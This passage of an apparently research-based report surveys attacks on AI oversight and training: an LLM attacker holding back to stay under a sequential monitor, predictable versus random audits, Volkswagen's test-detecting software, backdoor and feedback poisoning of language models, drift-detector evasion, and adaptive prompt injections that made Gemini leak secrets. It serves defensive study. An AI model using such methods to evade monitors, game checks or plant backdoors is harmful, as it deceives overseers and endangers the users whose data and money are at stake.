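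A second score, built for a 5% attack, multiplies by 5 after a bad decision and by 0.96 after a good one. Under that attack, each bad decision and the 19 good ones around it more than double the score, so it reaches 100 after about six bad decisions. The bank doesn't know which attack to expect, so it can run both scores and stop the system when their average reaches 100. The average of two fair bets is still a fair bet, so the limit on false alarms is unchanged. Averaging can delay the alarm slightly, because one score may have to reach 200 to bring the average to 100.

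The average of the two scores also works better against an attacker who first allows a run of good decisions. After 100 good decisions, the 30% score is so low that it would take 12 bad decisions in a row to reach 100, while the average would take six.

Singh's monitor does this with as many rates as there are decisions to watch, spaced evenly between the reference rate and 100%. Singh proves that, whatever the attacker does, the number of bad decisions above the reference level grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. With a monitor built for one rate, it can grow in proportion to the number of decisions. In one calculation for 100 decisions, the best possible attacker caused about 35 extra bad decisions against the single-rate monitor and 14 against Singh's. With 200 decisions, the figure for Singh's monitor rose only to about 20.

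In the example of 1,000 decisions, with a reference rate of 1% and a threshold of 100, Singh's bound is about 136 extra bad decisions, roughly half of the 275 without monitoring. This is the upper limit for any strategy, so most attackers would achieve much less. An attacker who went straight to a rate of 30% would usually set off the alarm within a few dozen decisions.

### Live monitoring and what it costs

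Singh tested the monitors on the banking agent in 48 sets of runs, each with up to 24 tasks after certification. A language model again controlled the attack. It had access to the monitor's exact rule, the current score and the result of every earlier task. An alarm ended the run permanently.

| | Runs stopped | Tasks carried out per run | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
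| Monitor for a single rate (50%) | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 |
| Monitor for a mixture of rates | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 |

The mixture cut violations by 68%. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 further runs without an attack.

When the system was under attack, monitoring cut the agent's work by about half, from 24 tasks to an average of 12.21. At the unmonitored rate of one violation in every two tasks, the roughly 11.8 tasks that the agent never did would have brought about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations that the monitor removed. The other 2.3 or so disappeared because the attacker held back to keep the score down, attacking 68% of tasks instead of 99%. Permanent shutdown also means that someone who only wants the bank's assistant out of service can achieve this by causing just enough violations to set off the alarm.

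Singh calculates that a perfect attacker would have done more damage, averaging 5.62 violations against the mixture and 5.92 against the single-rate monitor. Some of the mixture's measured advantage therefore came from the attacker's mistakes.

Even in the best case, several violations happened before the alarm. A monitor that waits for bad outcomes shortens an attack, but that helps little if the first transfer empties the account. It also needs time to gather evidence. When Singh replayed recorded attacks that lasted only four tasks, both monitors reduced the average number of violations from 2.00 to 1.56. Singh concludes that short deployments also need limits on what the system can do, such as a rule that blocks transfers to new payees.

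All of these results depend on prompt, accurate outcome records. The experiments checked the state of the simulated bank account after every task, and the attacker could not alter the result. At a real bank, the score can't reflect a theft until the customer disputes it, and a theft wrongly recorded as legitimate would lower the score.

### Announced tests and random checks

If checking a decision takes an investigator's time, the bank can't check them all, so it matters a great deal whether the attacker can predict which ones it will check.

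Suppose the bank can check only 20 of every 1,000 decisions. If it announces that it will re-test the first 20 in each thousand, the attacker pauses for those 20 and attacks during the other 980, so every re-test comes back clean. Re-testing every week instead of every month only makes the attacker pause more often. Each re-test is in effect a new certificate, and Singh's formula applies again to each unchecked stretch.

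Now suppose the bank checks the same number of decisions, but picks them at random after the system has made them, each with a 2% probability. On average, the first bad decision it checks is the 50th bad one. If an attack makes 30% of decisions bad, that takes about 167 decisions in total. There is a 36% chance that the bank checks none of the first 50 bad decisions, and a 5% chance that it checks none of the first 148. Checking 4% of decisions instead lowers the average to the 25th bad decision.

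The bank can't shut the system down at the first bad decision it finds, because clean systems make mistakes too. At a normal error rate of 1%, checking 2% of 1,000 decisions has an 18% chance of finding at least one ordinary mistake. Using the checked decisions to update a running score solves this, but the score is then updated with about 20 results per 1,000 decisions instead of 1,000, so it reacts far more slowly.

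Random checks can also miss short attacks. If an attack is active for a share s of the period, and the bank tests the system at K random moments, the chance that all K tests miss the attack is (1 − s)^K. An attack that lasts 3 days in a 30-day month escapes four random tests 66% of the time and 30 random tests 4% of the time. Singh points out that spreading the same number of tests over a longer period makes such an attack easier to miss. Random selection protects the bank only if the attacker can't tell in advance which decisions the bank will check. Singh's experiment with hints suggests that even unreliable clues would help an attacker.

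### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators met the same problem with car emissions, and Singh cites such cases as a precedent. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To earn it, a car had to run on rollers in a laboratory, following a public speed profile that lasts 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that a public standard makes the test fair and repeatable, but also lets a manufacturer write software that recognises it. Volkswagen's software checked signs such as the time and distance driven, and switched off some of the pollution controls if they didn't match the test.

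According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 that met emissions limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. One exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, although both had passed the standard laboratory cycle. The third stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014 and installed new software that it said would fix the problem. One of the people behind the road tests recalls in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* that California retested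 some of the recalled cars in May 2015 and found that their emissions were lower but still over the limit, and that the cheating software was still in place.

The EPA responded by making its tests less predictable. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, told manufacturers that the agency might now add tests under any conditions a car could meet in normal use. Bloomberg reported that the agency would also borrow more cars from their owners for surprise checks. Christopher Grundler, an EPA official, said manufacturers "don't need to know" what the new tests would involve.

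Contag and colleagues searched the engine software itself and found a potential cheating device in 406 of 926 versions. The search worked because they already knew what Volkswagen's code looked like. Similarly, a bank can look for a backdoor more easily once it has seen the trigger.

The comparison with AI attacks has limits. Volkswagen was cheating on its own product, so the authorities knew whom to punish. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, which gives other manufacturers a reason not to cheat. A gang that attacks a bank from abroad may never be identified. Road testers can also measure a car's emissions directly with an instrument, whereas a bank that picks a payment at random to check still has to find out whether the customer made it.

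## Experiments on poisoned data and poisoned feedback

The bank trains its next model on the same outcome records that its monitor uses, so anyone who can corrupt those records can distort the results of both. Checking new data before training on it is an obvious precaution. Experiments since 2008 show which corrupted data gets past such checks and which other defences help.

### What data-quality checks can catch

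Most routine data checks are meant to catch accidents, such as a file loaded twice, but they also catch careless poisoning. The table shows six common checks applied to the bank's payment records.

| Check | What it measures | Poisoning it can expose | Poisoning it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether each record has the right fields and plausible values | Clumsy records from an automated script | Real payments, which always have the right format |
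| Duplicates | Whether a record appears more than once | One payment copied hundreds of times | Copies with small changes, such as a few cents more or less |
| Volume | How much data arrives, and from which sources | A sudden flood of records | A few hundred records among millions |
| Outliers | How far a record lies from the others | A single very strange payment | A group of strange payments that resemble each other |
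| Label agreement | Whether a second person or model would give the same label | Thefts labelled as honest payments | Records with correct labels |
| Provenance | Where a record came from and who has changed it | Files from an unknown supplier, or files altered on the way | Records from ordinary-looking accounts that a gang controls |

A patient gang's practice payments could pass all six checks, because the checks examine only the records and the harm appears in the model trained on them. The bank could instead measure how each record affects the model, which researchers tried in one of the earliest poisoning experiments.

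### Poisoning a spam filter with spam

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in good mail, then combines the scores of the most indicative words in a message. The experiment assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter, for example every week, on all the mail it receives, so anyone who can email the organisation can add to the training data.

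The attackers sent spam filled with ordinary words. The organisation correctly labelled it as spam, so a label check would have found nothing wrong. But after retraining, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to reject good mail. One version of the attack used the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups. Adding 101 of these messages to 10,000 others, so that they made up 1% of the training mail, caused the filter to misclassify 36% of good messages.

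A volume check might have caught this attack if it had counted words rather than messages. When the attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

A more selective attack needed far fewer words. For example, a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target email changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

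Nelson and colleagues' main defence was to test each message before training the filter on it. They trained one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compared the two filters' mistakes on 50 other messages. Averaged over five different samples, adding a word-stuffed message reduced the number of good messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while adding an ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every word-stuffed message and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test.

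The same defence failed against the selective attack. That attack's messages make the filter more likely to misclassify one future email, which is not among the 50 that the defender tests. The bank would have the same difficulty detecting a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

### Attacks built to pass outlier filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five outlier filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the training data. One measured how far each record lay from the average of its class, such as the average spam message. Another measured the distance to the record's nearest neighbours, and a third trained a model on all the data and removed the records it fitted worst.

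The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but the designers of those attacks had not planned for a filter. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade the filters, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. With the filters in place, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a model that classified film reviews from 12% to 29%.

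Part of the method was to put the poisoned records close together. A filter that compares a record with its five nearest neighbours will accept a very strange record if five others sit beside it. This doesn't work against a filter that measures distance from the average of a class, because a few poisoned records barely move the average. But that stability also lets the attacker work out in advance which records the filter will accept, and choose the most damaging ones among them.

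Koh and colleagues also proved that, for two common kinds of simple classifier, repeated copies of just two poisoned records, one in each class, can do as much damage as any other set that passes a fixed filter. A duplicate check would catch exact copies, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each one.

The attackers in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and a real attacker would rarely know all three. The filters also ran without human review, and a person who read one of the poisoned emails might have noticed that it made no sense. The error rates therefore apply to well-informed attacks on automatic filters, and a typical attacker would probably do less damage.

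### How much poison a language model needs

Language models learn from far more text than any spam filter, and much of it comes from public websites that anyone can edit. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of this text. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with some ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model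 write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to make the backdoor work at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

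A check based on percentages therefore becomes weaker as the training data grows. Suppose a developer investigates any source that supplies more than 0.003% of the text. The developer would catch the 250 documents in the smallest model's data, but would miss about 4,600 documents of the same length in the largest model's data, enough for 18 such attacks.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found the same for classifiers that screen a language model's conversations for harmful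 content. These classifiers are closer to the bank's case because they decide what to block.

The number 250 applies to a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a model carry out a complicated fraud might need more. A filter could also spot the random fragments fairly easily. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers usually add later. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

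A limit on the absolute number of poisoned examples may not work for every attack either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned data that makes a model warmer towards Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. A mix of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Both mixes were 40% poisoned, and the paper interprets the result as evidence that the percentage matters. However, the result would be the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect.

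### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make poisoning worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small language model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the resulting 5,000 lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. But when they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

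In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the lists don't show which of them goes with German. The model seems to link German to the number task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simplified formula for the share of the hidden behaviour that the model picks up:

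L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which the researchers chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves L unchanged. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions likewise reduced the German answers to zero.

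The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They trained a classifier on these and some correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When those other digits carried the patch, the classifier misread 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data.

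This is a problem for a bank that buys records from a supplier and tests them separately. A trial model trained on the supplier's batch may behave perfectly, while a model trained on that batch plus the bank's own similar records may contain a backdoor. The bank would have to test the model trained on the full mixture, and the test would need to include the trigger. So far the evidence comes from small models and from poisoned data that researchers made themselves, and the attack in the number-list experiment required at least a few hundred poisoned examples.

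Harmful training data can pass a safety screen, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data despite moderation systems. It also reports that, among 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were significantly more susceptible.

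### Poisoning a model with votes

Many developers also train language models on ratings from ordinary users, who mark answers as good or bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports a way for a malicious user to exploit this training, despite the apparent safeguard that users can't write the answers.

An attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such animal exists, which is true, if it lands tails. The attacker then rates the false answer as good and the true answer as bad. Because the model wrote both answers, the records look like normal feedback. When the developer next trains on the ratings, the model changes for everyone who uses it.

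Hillel and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from the attacker. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false claim about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. In a similar test with false financial headlines, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still had a strong effect. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who reran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

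The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Computer code was an exception, as the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs after just 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than teach it a new fact. If so, the multiple-choice results are more relevant to a payment model, which only chooses between approving and blocking.

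The experiment did not involve a live product, so it could not test any safeguards that commercial developers may have. People have tried to corrupt real systems through feedback, including Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

### Attacks on drift detectors

A drift detector monitors incoming data for changes and can trigger retraining when it finds one. Attackers can exploit this by causing a false alarm or preventing a real one. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most detectors treat drift as unrelated to the model in use. But an attacker changes the data because of how the model behaves.

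Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, tested five standard drift detectors on twelve data streams, changing the labels of 5% to 25% of the records at random. As the share of false labels rose, the detectors increasingly failed to update the model at the right time, and in many cases its accuracy fell close to that of guessing. Their own detector, which limits the influence of suspicious records, showed no sharp decline on any stream. However, random false labels are a crude attack, and someone who knew how this detector worked might do better.

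Drift alarms are also a poor sign of data poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared a detector's alarms with the location of poisoned records in network traffic from internet-connected devices. Few alarms coincided with poisoning, and there was no clear overlap when the attackers had flipped labels.

Some changes escape a detector because of the periods it compares. Suppose the bank's detector compares each seven-day period with a reference month, during which a gang sent ten small fraudulent payments a day. The gang then switches to seventy payments every Saturday, when fewer investigators are at work. Every seven-day period still contains seventy fraudulent payments, so the detector finds no change. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) worked out exactly which patterns each common type of detector misses in this way. Their tests on artificial data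 matched the theory with one exception.

The bank could add a second detector that compares five-day periods, because a pattern would then have to evade both detectors. But the bank may not want to give up seven-day periods, which prevent false alarms about ordinary weekends even though they also hide the gang's Saturdays. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, one-day periods set off alarms at weekends, when people use water differently, while one-week periods mainly picked out the leak.

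Other systems use drift detectors to choose new training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies malware classifiers of this kind. The detector selects the most unusual programs, analysts label them, and the classifier retrains on them. An attacker can take a harmless program, add a trigger that makes it look unusual, and wait for the detector to select it. The analysts correctly label it harmless, and the classifier may learn to classify any program with the trigger as harmless.

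To benefit, the attacker must then get malware with the same trigger past the classifier without the detector selecting it for inspection. Yang and colleagues found that some attacks that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the detector. Combining the classifier and detector can therefore make evasion harder, although it also gives the attacker a way to poison the training data.

### Errors that a loop keeps alive

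An automatic feedback loop can preserve an error even without an attack. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) studies software that uses past records to decide where to send police.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but old records list 11 crimes in district A and 10 in district B. Each day, software sends the only police patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds one crime wherever it goes. After 100 days, the records list 111 crimes in A and 10 in B. Every new entry is true, but the records make A look about eleven times as dangerous as B, and more data makes the error worse because the software decides where the data comes from.

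Ensign and colleagues use a mathematical model to prove why such a loop keeps reinforcing itself. Reports from residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. Correcting the data before it enters the software removes the effect and allows the software to learn the true crime rates. In the example, the police could record crimes found per patrol and send some patrols to both districts.

The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a widely used policing program. They found that it marked mainly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots. Arrests there then became new training data.

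An attacker can exploit the same weakness in a bank's payment model. Once fake customers' disputes have trained the model to block an honest shop, the blocked payments provide no feedback to correct the error, so it can persist long after the fake customers have left.

The bank can break the loop by letting through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, to find out which blocks would have been mistakes. The monitor in the earlier example flagged about 10,000 honest payments and 95 thefts a day. If the bank blocked all flagged payments except a random 1%, it would let through about 100 honest payments a day and, on average, one theft.

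### Defences and their limits

Testing new data against trusted records has some of the clearest evidence of any defence in these experiments. It caught every word-stuffed message in the 2008 spam experiment. A bank could keep a set of payments that investigators have checked by hand, never train on them, and reject any update that makes the model perform worse on them. This should catch poisoning that damages the model broadly. It won't catch poisoning meant to get one unusual kind of payment approved, unless the trusted set contains payments of that kind.

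Limiting the influence of each training record helps even when nobody can tell which records are bad. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists several methods, including voting among several models and capping how far a record can move the model during training. Suppose a bank uses a fixed rule to assign each record to exactly one of 101 models, and the models vote on every payment. If 80 vote to block a payment and 21 vote to approve it, an attacker must change at least 30 votes to get it approved. Each poisoned record affects only one model, so the attacker needs at least 30 of them, whatever they contain.

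That guarantee is real, but attackers who control several hundred records may still succeed, and each model learns from less than 1% of the data, which probably makes it less accurate. Cruder limits can make poisoning more effective. Koh and colleagues found this with stronger regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from relying too much on single examples.

The bank can also limit how much feedback it accepts from each source. If it takes only one rating per account, an attacker who needs 100 ratings must control 100 accounts. This gives more protection when accounts are expensive to fake, such as bank accounts that require an identity check, than when an attacker needs only an email address, which is nearly free.

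Such limits require good provenance records, because the bank has to know which data share a source. These records also let it delete everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. But data from a reputable source can still be unsafe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Data provenance records also don't help if a supplier has hidden an undetectable backdoor in a finished model.

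Keeping source labels out of the training examples may also help prevent backdoors. In Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiment, the backdoor disappeared in all nine settings where the researchers removed the users' names, because nothing then distinguished the poisoned lists from the clean ones. A supplier's name or template could serve as a trigger in the same way. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but haven't tested how well this works. The bank could keep the supplier's name in a separate log that is available to investigators but not to the model.

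Delaying training on new records gives the bank time to find poisoned ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that when correct labels arrive late, poisoned records can enter retraining before anyone detects them. If the bank usually needs 45 days to uncover a gang and trains only on records at least 60 days old, it can usually delete the gang's records before training. But the model also learns about new evasion tricks 60 days late, a gap analysts can partly cover with temporary blocking rules.

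If poison has already reached the model, the bank can restore an earlier version, but only if it kept one from before the poisoning began and knows when that was. If a gang started six months ago, last month's model is poisoned too. The bank would have to restore an older version, losing what the model had since learned from honest customers, or retrain from scratch without the suspect records. Training the current model on more clean data is easier, but in Souly and colleagues' experiment it weakened the backdoor only slowly, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments the wrong kind of clean data made it stronger.

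## Experiments on repeated testing and retraining

A bank with clean training data still has to test whether its newest model resists attack. The usual approach is to rerun the attacks that worked on the old model, then train the new one on any that still succeed. A good score after retraining could mean that the model has become hard to attack, or only that it resists the attacks in the test. Researchers can tell the difference by testing the retrained model against new attacks designed for it.

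### How Google tested and retrained Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an unusually detailed account of this cycle, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025). Its researchers attacked Gemini 2.0, trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks that worked, and then attacked Gemini 2.5. Google has since replaced both models, so the reported success rates don't describe its current ones.

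The researchers gave Gemini access to a simulated email account or calendar and put an invented secret, such as a passport number, into each test conversation. In the email scenario, the user asked Gemini to summarize the latest email, which the attacker had sent. The attack succeeded if Gemini emailed the secret to the attacker. In the calendar scenario, the user asked about a meeting invitation from the attacker, and the attack succeeded if Gemini copied the secret into the description of the shared event.

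The attacker could plant text in the email or invitation, but couldn't change the user's request and didn't know the secret. The attacker could first try the text on Gemini thousands of times in made-up conversations. With some attack methods, the attacker could also see how likely Gemini was to give a particular answer. The researchers then measured the attack success rate of the best text from each method, meaning the share of new conversations in which it extracted the secret.

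Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues next added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in the calendar scenario. Four changed what the model read:

- a description of prompt injection with examples
- markers around untrusted text
- a paraphrase of that text by another model
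- a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information

The other four tried to detect attacks:

- a filter for statistically unusual text
- a check by Gemini of its own answer
- a second model that compared the answer with the untrusted text
- a second model that compared the answer with the user's request

Against texts prepared for the undefended model, the warning worked much better than the other three prompt changes, and the detectors had middling results. The filter for unusual text, set to flag 1% of harmless texts by mistake, let the best attack succeed more than 90% of the time. The researchers then prepared new texts against each defence. In 16 of 24 combinations of defence and attack method, the new texts did at least as well as the old ones.

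In the other eight, the old text did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences disrupt the search for an attack without making the model safer. A tester who ran only new attacks could therefore also overestimate a defence, so the old attacks are worth keeping in the test.

### What adversarial training changed

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated conversations involving many tools and kinds of private information. They used their attack methods to find planted texts that worked, and had another model expand these into thousands of examples. For each example, they produced a safe response in which Gemini ignored the planted instruction and completed the user's task. They trained Gemini on these pairs and added training that rewarded safe behaviour.

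The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar scenario tested whether the training carried over to a new tool. The table shows the results of new attacks on each model, in which the secret was a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic generate ordinary sentences, while Beam Search adds random-looking strings.

| Scenario and attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
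|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the attacks' success rate fell by about 47% on average, which matches the drop in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But Beam Search accounts for 60% of the total drop, and a real attacker would choose the most effective method, which was TAP in both scenarios. TAP's success rate fell by 46 points in the email scenario and only 5 in the calendar scenario.

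The training created some resistance, including to attacks through a tool it hadn't covered. It didn't obviously make the model less useful, since Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. But more capable models weren't automatically more resistant. The researchers had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack.

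### Why the fixed test set misled

Before running the new attacks, Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts. The planted texts came from attacks on Gemini 2.0, and they succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the new attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

One problem is that the test used texts that attackers had tuned to Gemini 2.0. A fixed test of the bank's payment model can have the same problem. If the bank lowered its threshold from 70 to 60, it would stop the thief's four €750 payments, which each scored 60, and a fixed test of those payments would show no successful attacks. But a thief who takes over the customer's own laptop avoids the 30 points for an unfamiliar device, and in the daytime can send the whole €3,000 in a single payment that scores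 55.

Gemini 2.5 had also trained on texts produced by the same family of attack methods as the test, which probably made the old attacks easier to recognise. But the tools in the fixed test were new to it, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The 18% from the fixed test is also an average over many texts, five tools and three kinds of secret, while 94.6% is the result for the best text that one method found in one scenario, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. But the best text matters more to an attacker than the average, because anyone who finds it can send it to thousands of people.

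Other defences have failed in a similar way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, the warning alone had limited new TAP attacks in the same scenario to a 10.8% success rate, so it probably accounts for most of the reduction. The warning can also block useful work, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be overfitted to their simple test, in which the attacker needed only one extra action from the model.

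### New pages and retrained detectors

A fixed test can also mislead if it contains too few kinds of attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use websites on people's behalf. Their attack pages showed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in, whose buttons led to a harmful page or download. An attack succeeded if the agent typed into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the harmful file.

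The study compared an older fixed set, whose pop-ups openly stated the harmful task, with its own fixed pages and with pages adapted to each defence. The attacker had up to ten attempts to adapt each page. The table gives success rates for an agent that saw both a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields.

| Defence | Older fixed set | New fixed pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
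| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not applicable |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, which checks screenshots | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

All three defences scored perfectly on the older test set. WARD-2B failed when the style of attack changed, even before anyone had adapted a page to that defence. SnapGuard blocked most of the new fixed pages but failed once the attacker had its feedback. Replacing the old test set with a newer one would have exposed WARD-2B's weakness but not SnapGuard's.

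Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, and the attack success rate on those pages fell from 87.0% to 0%. But the detector also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups with the same design, up from 1.1%. On harmless pop-ups based on the older set, false alarms rose from 0% to 42.1%. The detector seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups in general, which would lower the attack success rate even if it couldn't tell malicious pop-ups from harmless ones.

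A retest needs new harmless examples as well as new attacks. DeAction, for example, raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, so part of its apparent protection came from stopping ordinary work. The agent in the study ran on a small open model, and larger models might do better. But adapted pages that succeeded against this agent also succeeded against agents built on two other models, with average success rates of 84% to 95%.

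### A weak Go player that beat a superhuman one

The longest cycles of attack and retraining come from the board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and usually searches through possible continuations before it moves. More search makes it stronger, and with 4,096 search steps per move it plays far better than any human.

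The researchers trained an attacking program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network about any position, but in a game it could only make legal moves. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. With this tactic, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't use search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as was used to train KataGo.

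The researchers fixed this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness, leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. It still won 72% against the version without the rule at ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move.

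Human amateurs could beat the attacker, although it reliably defeated a program that no human could match in ordinary play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

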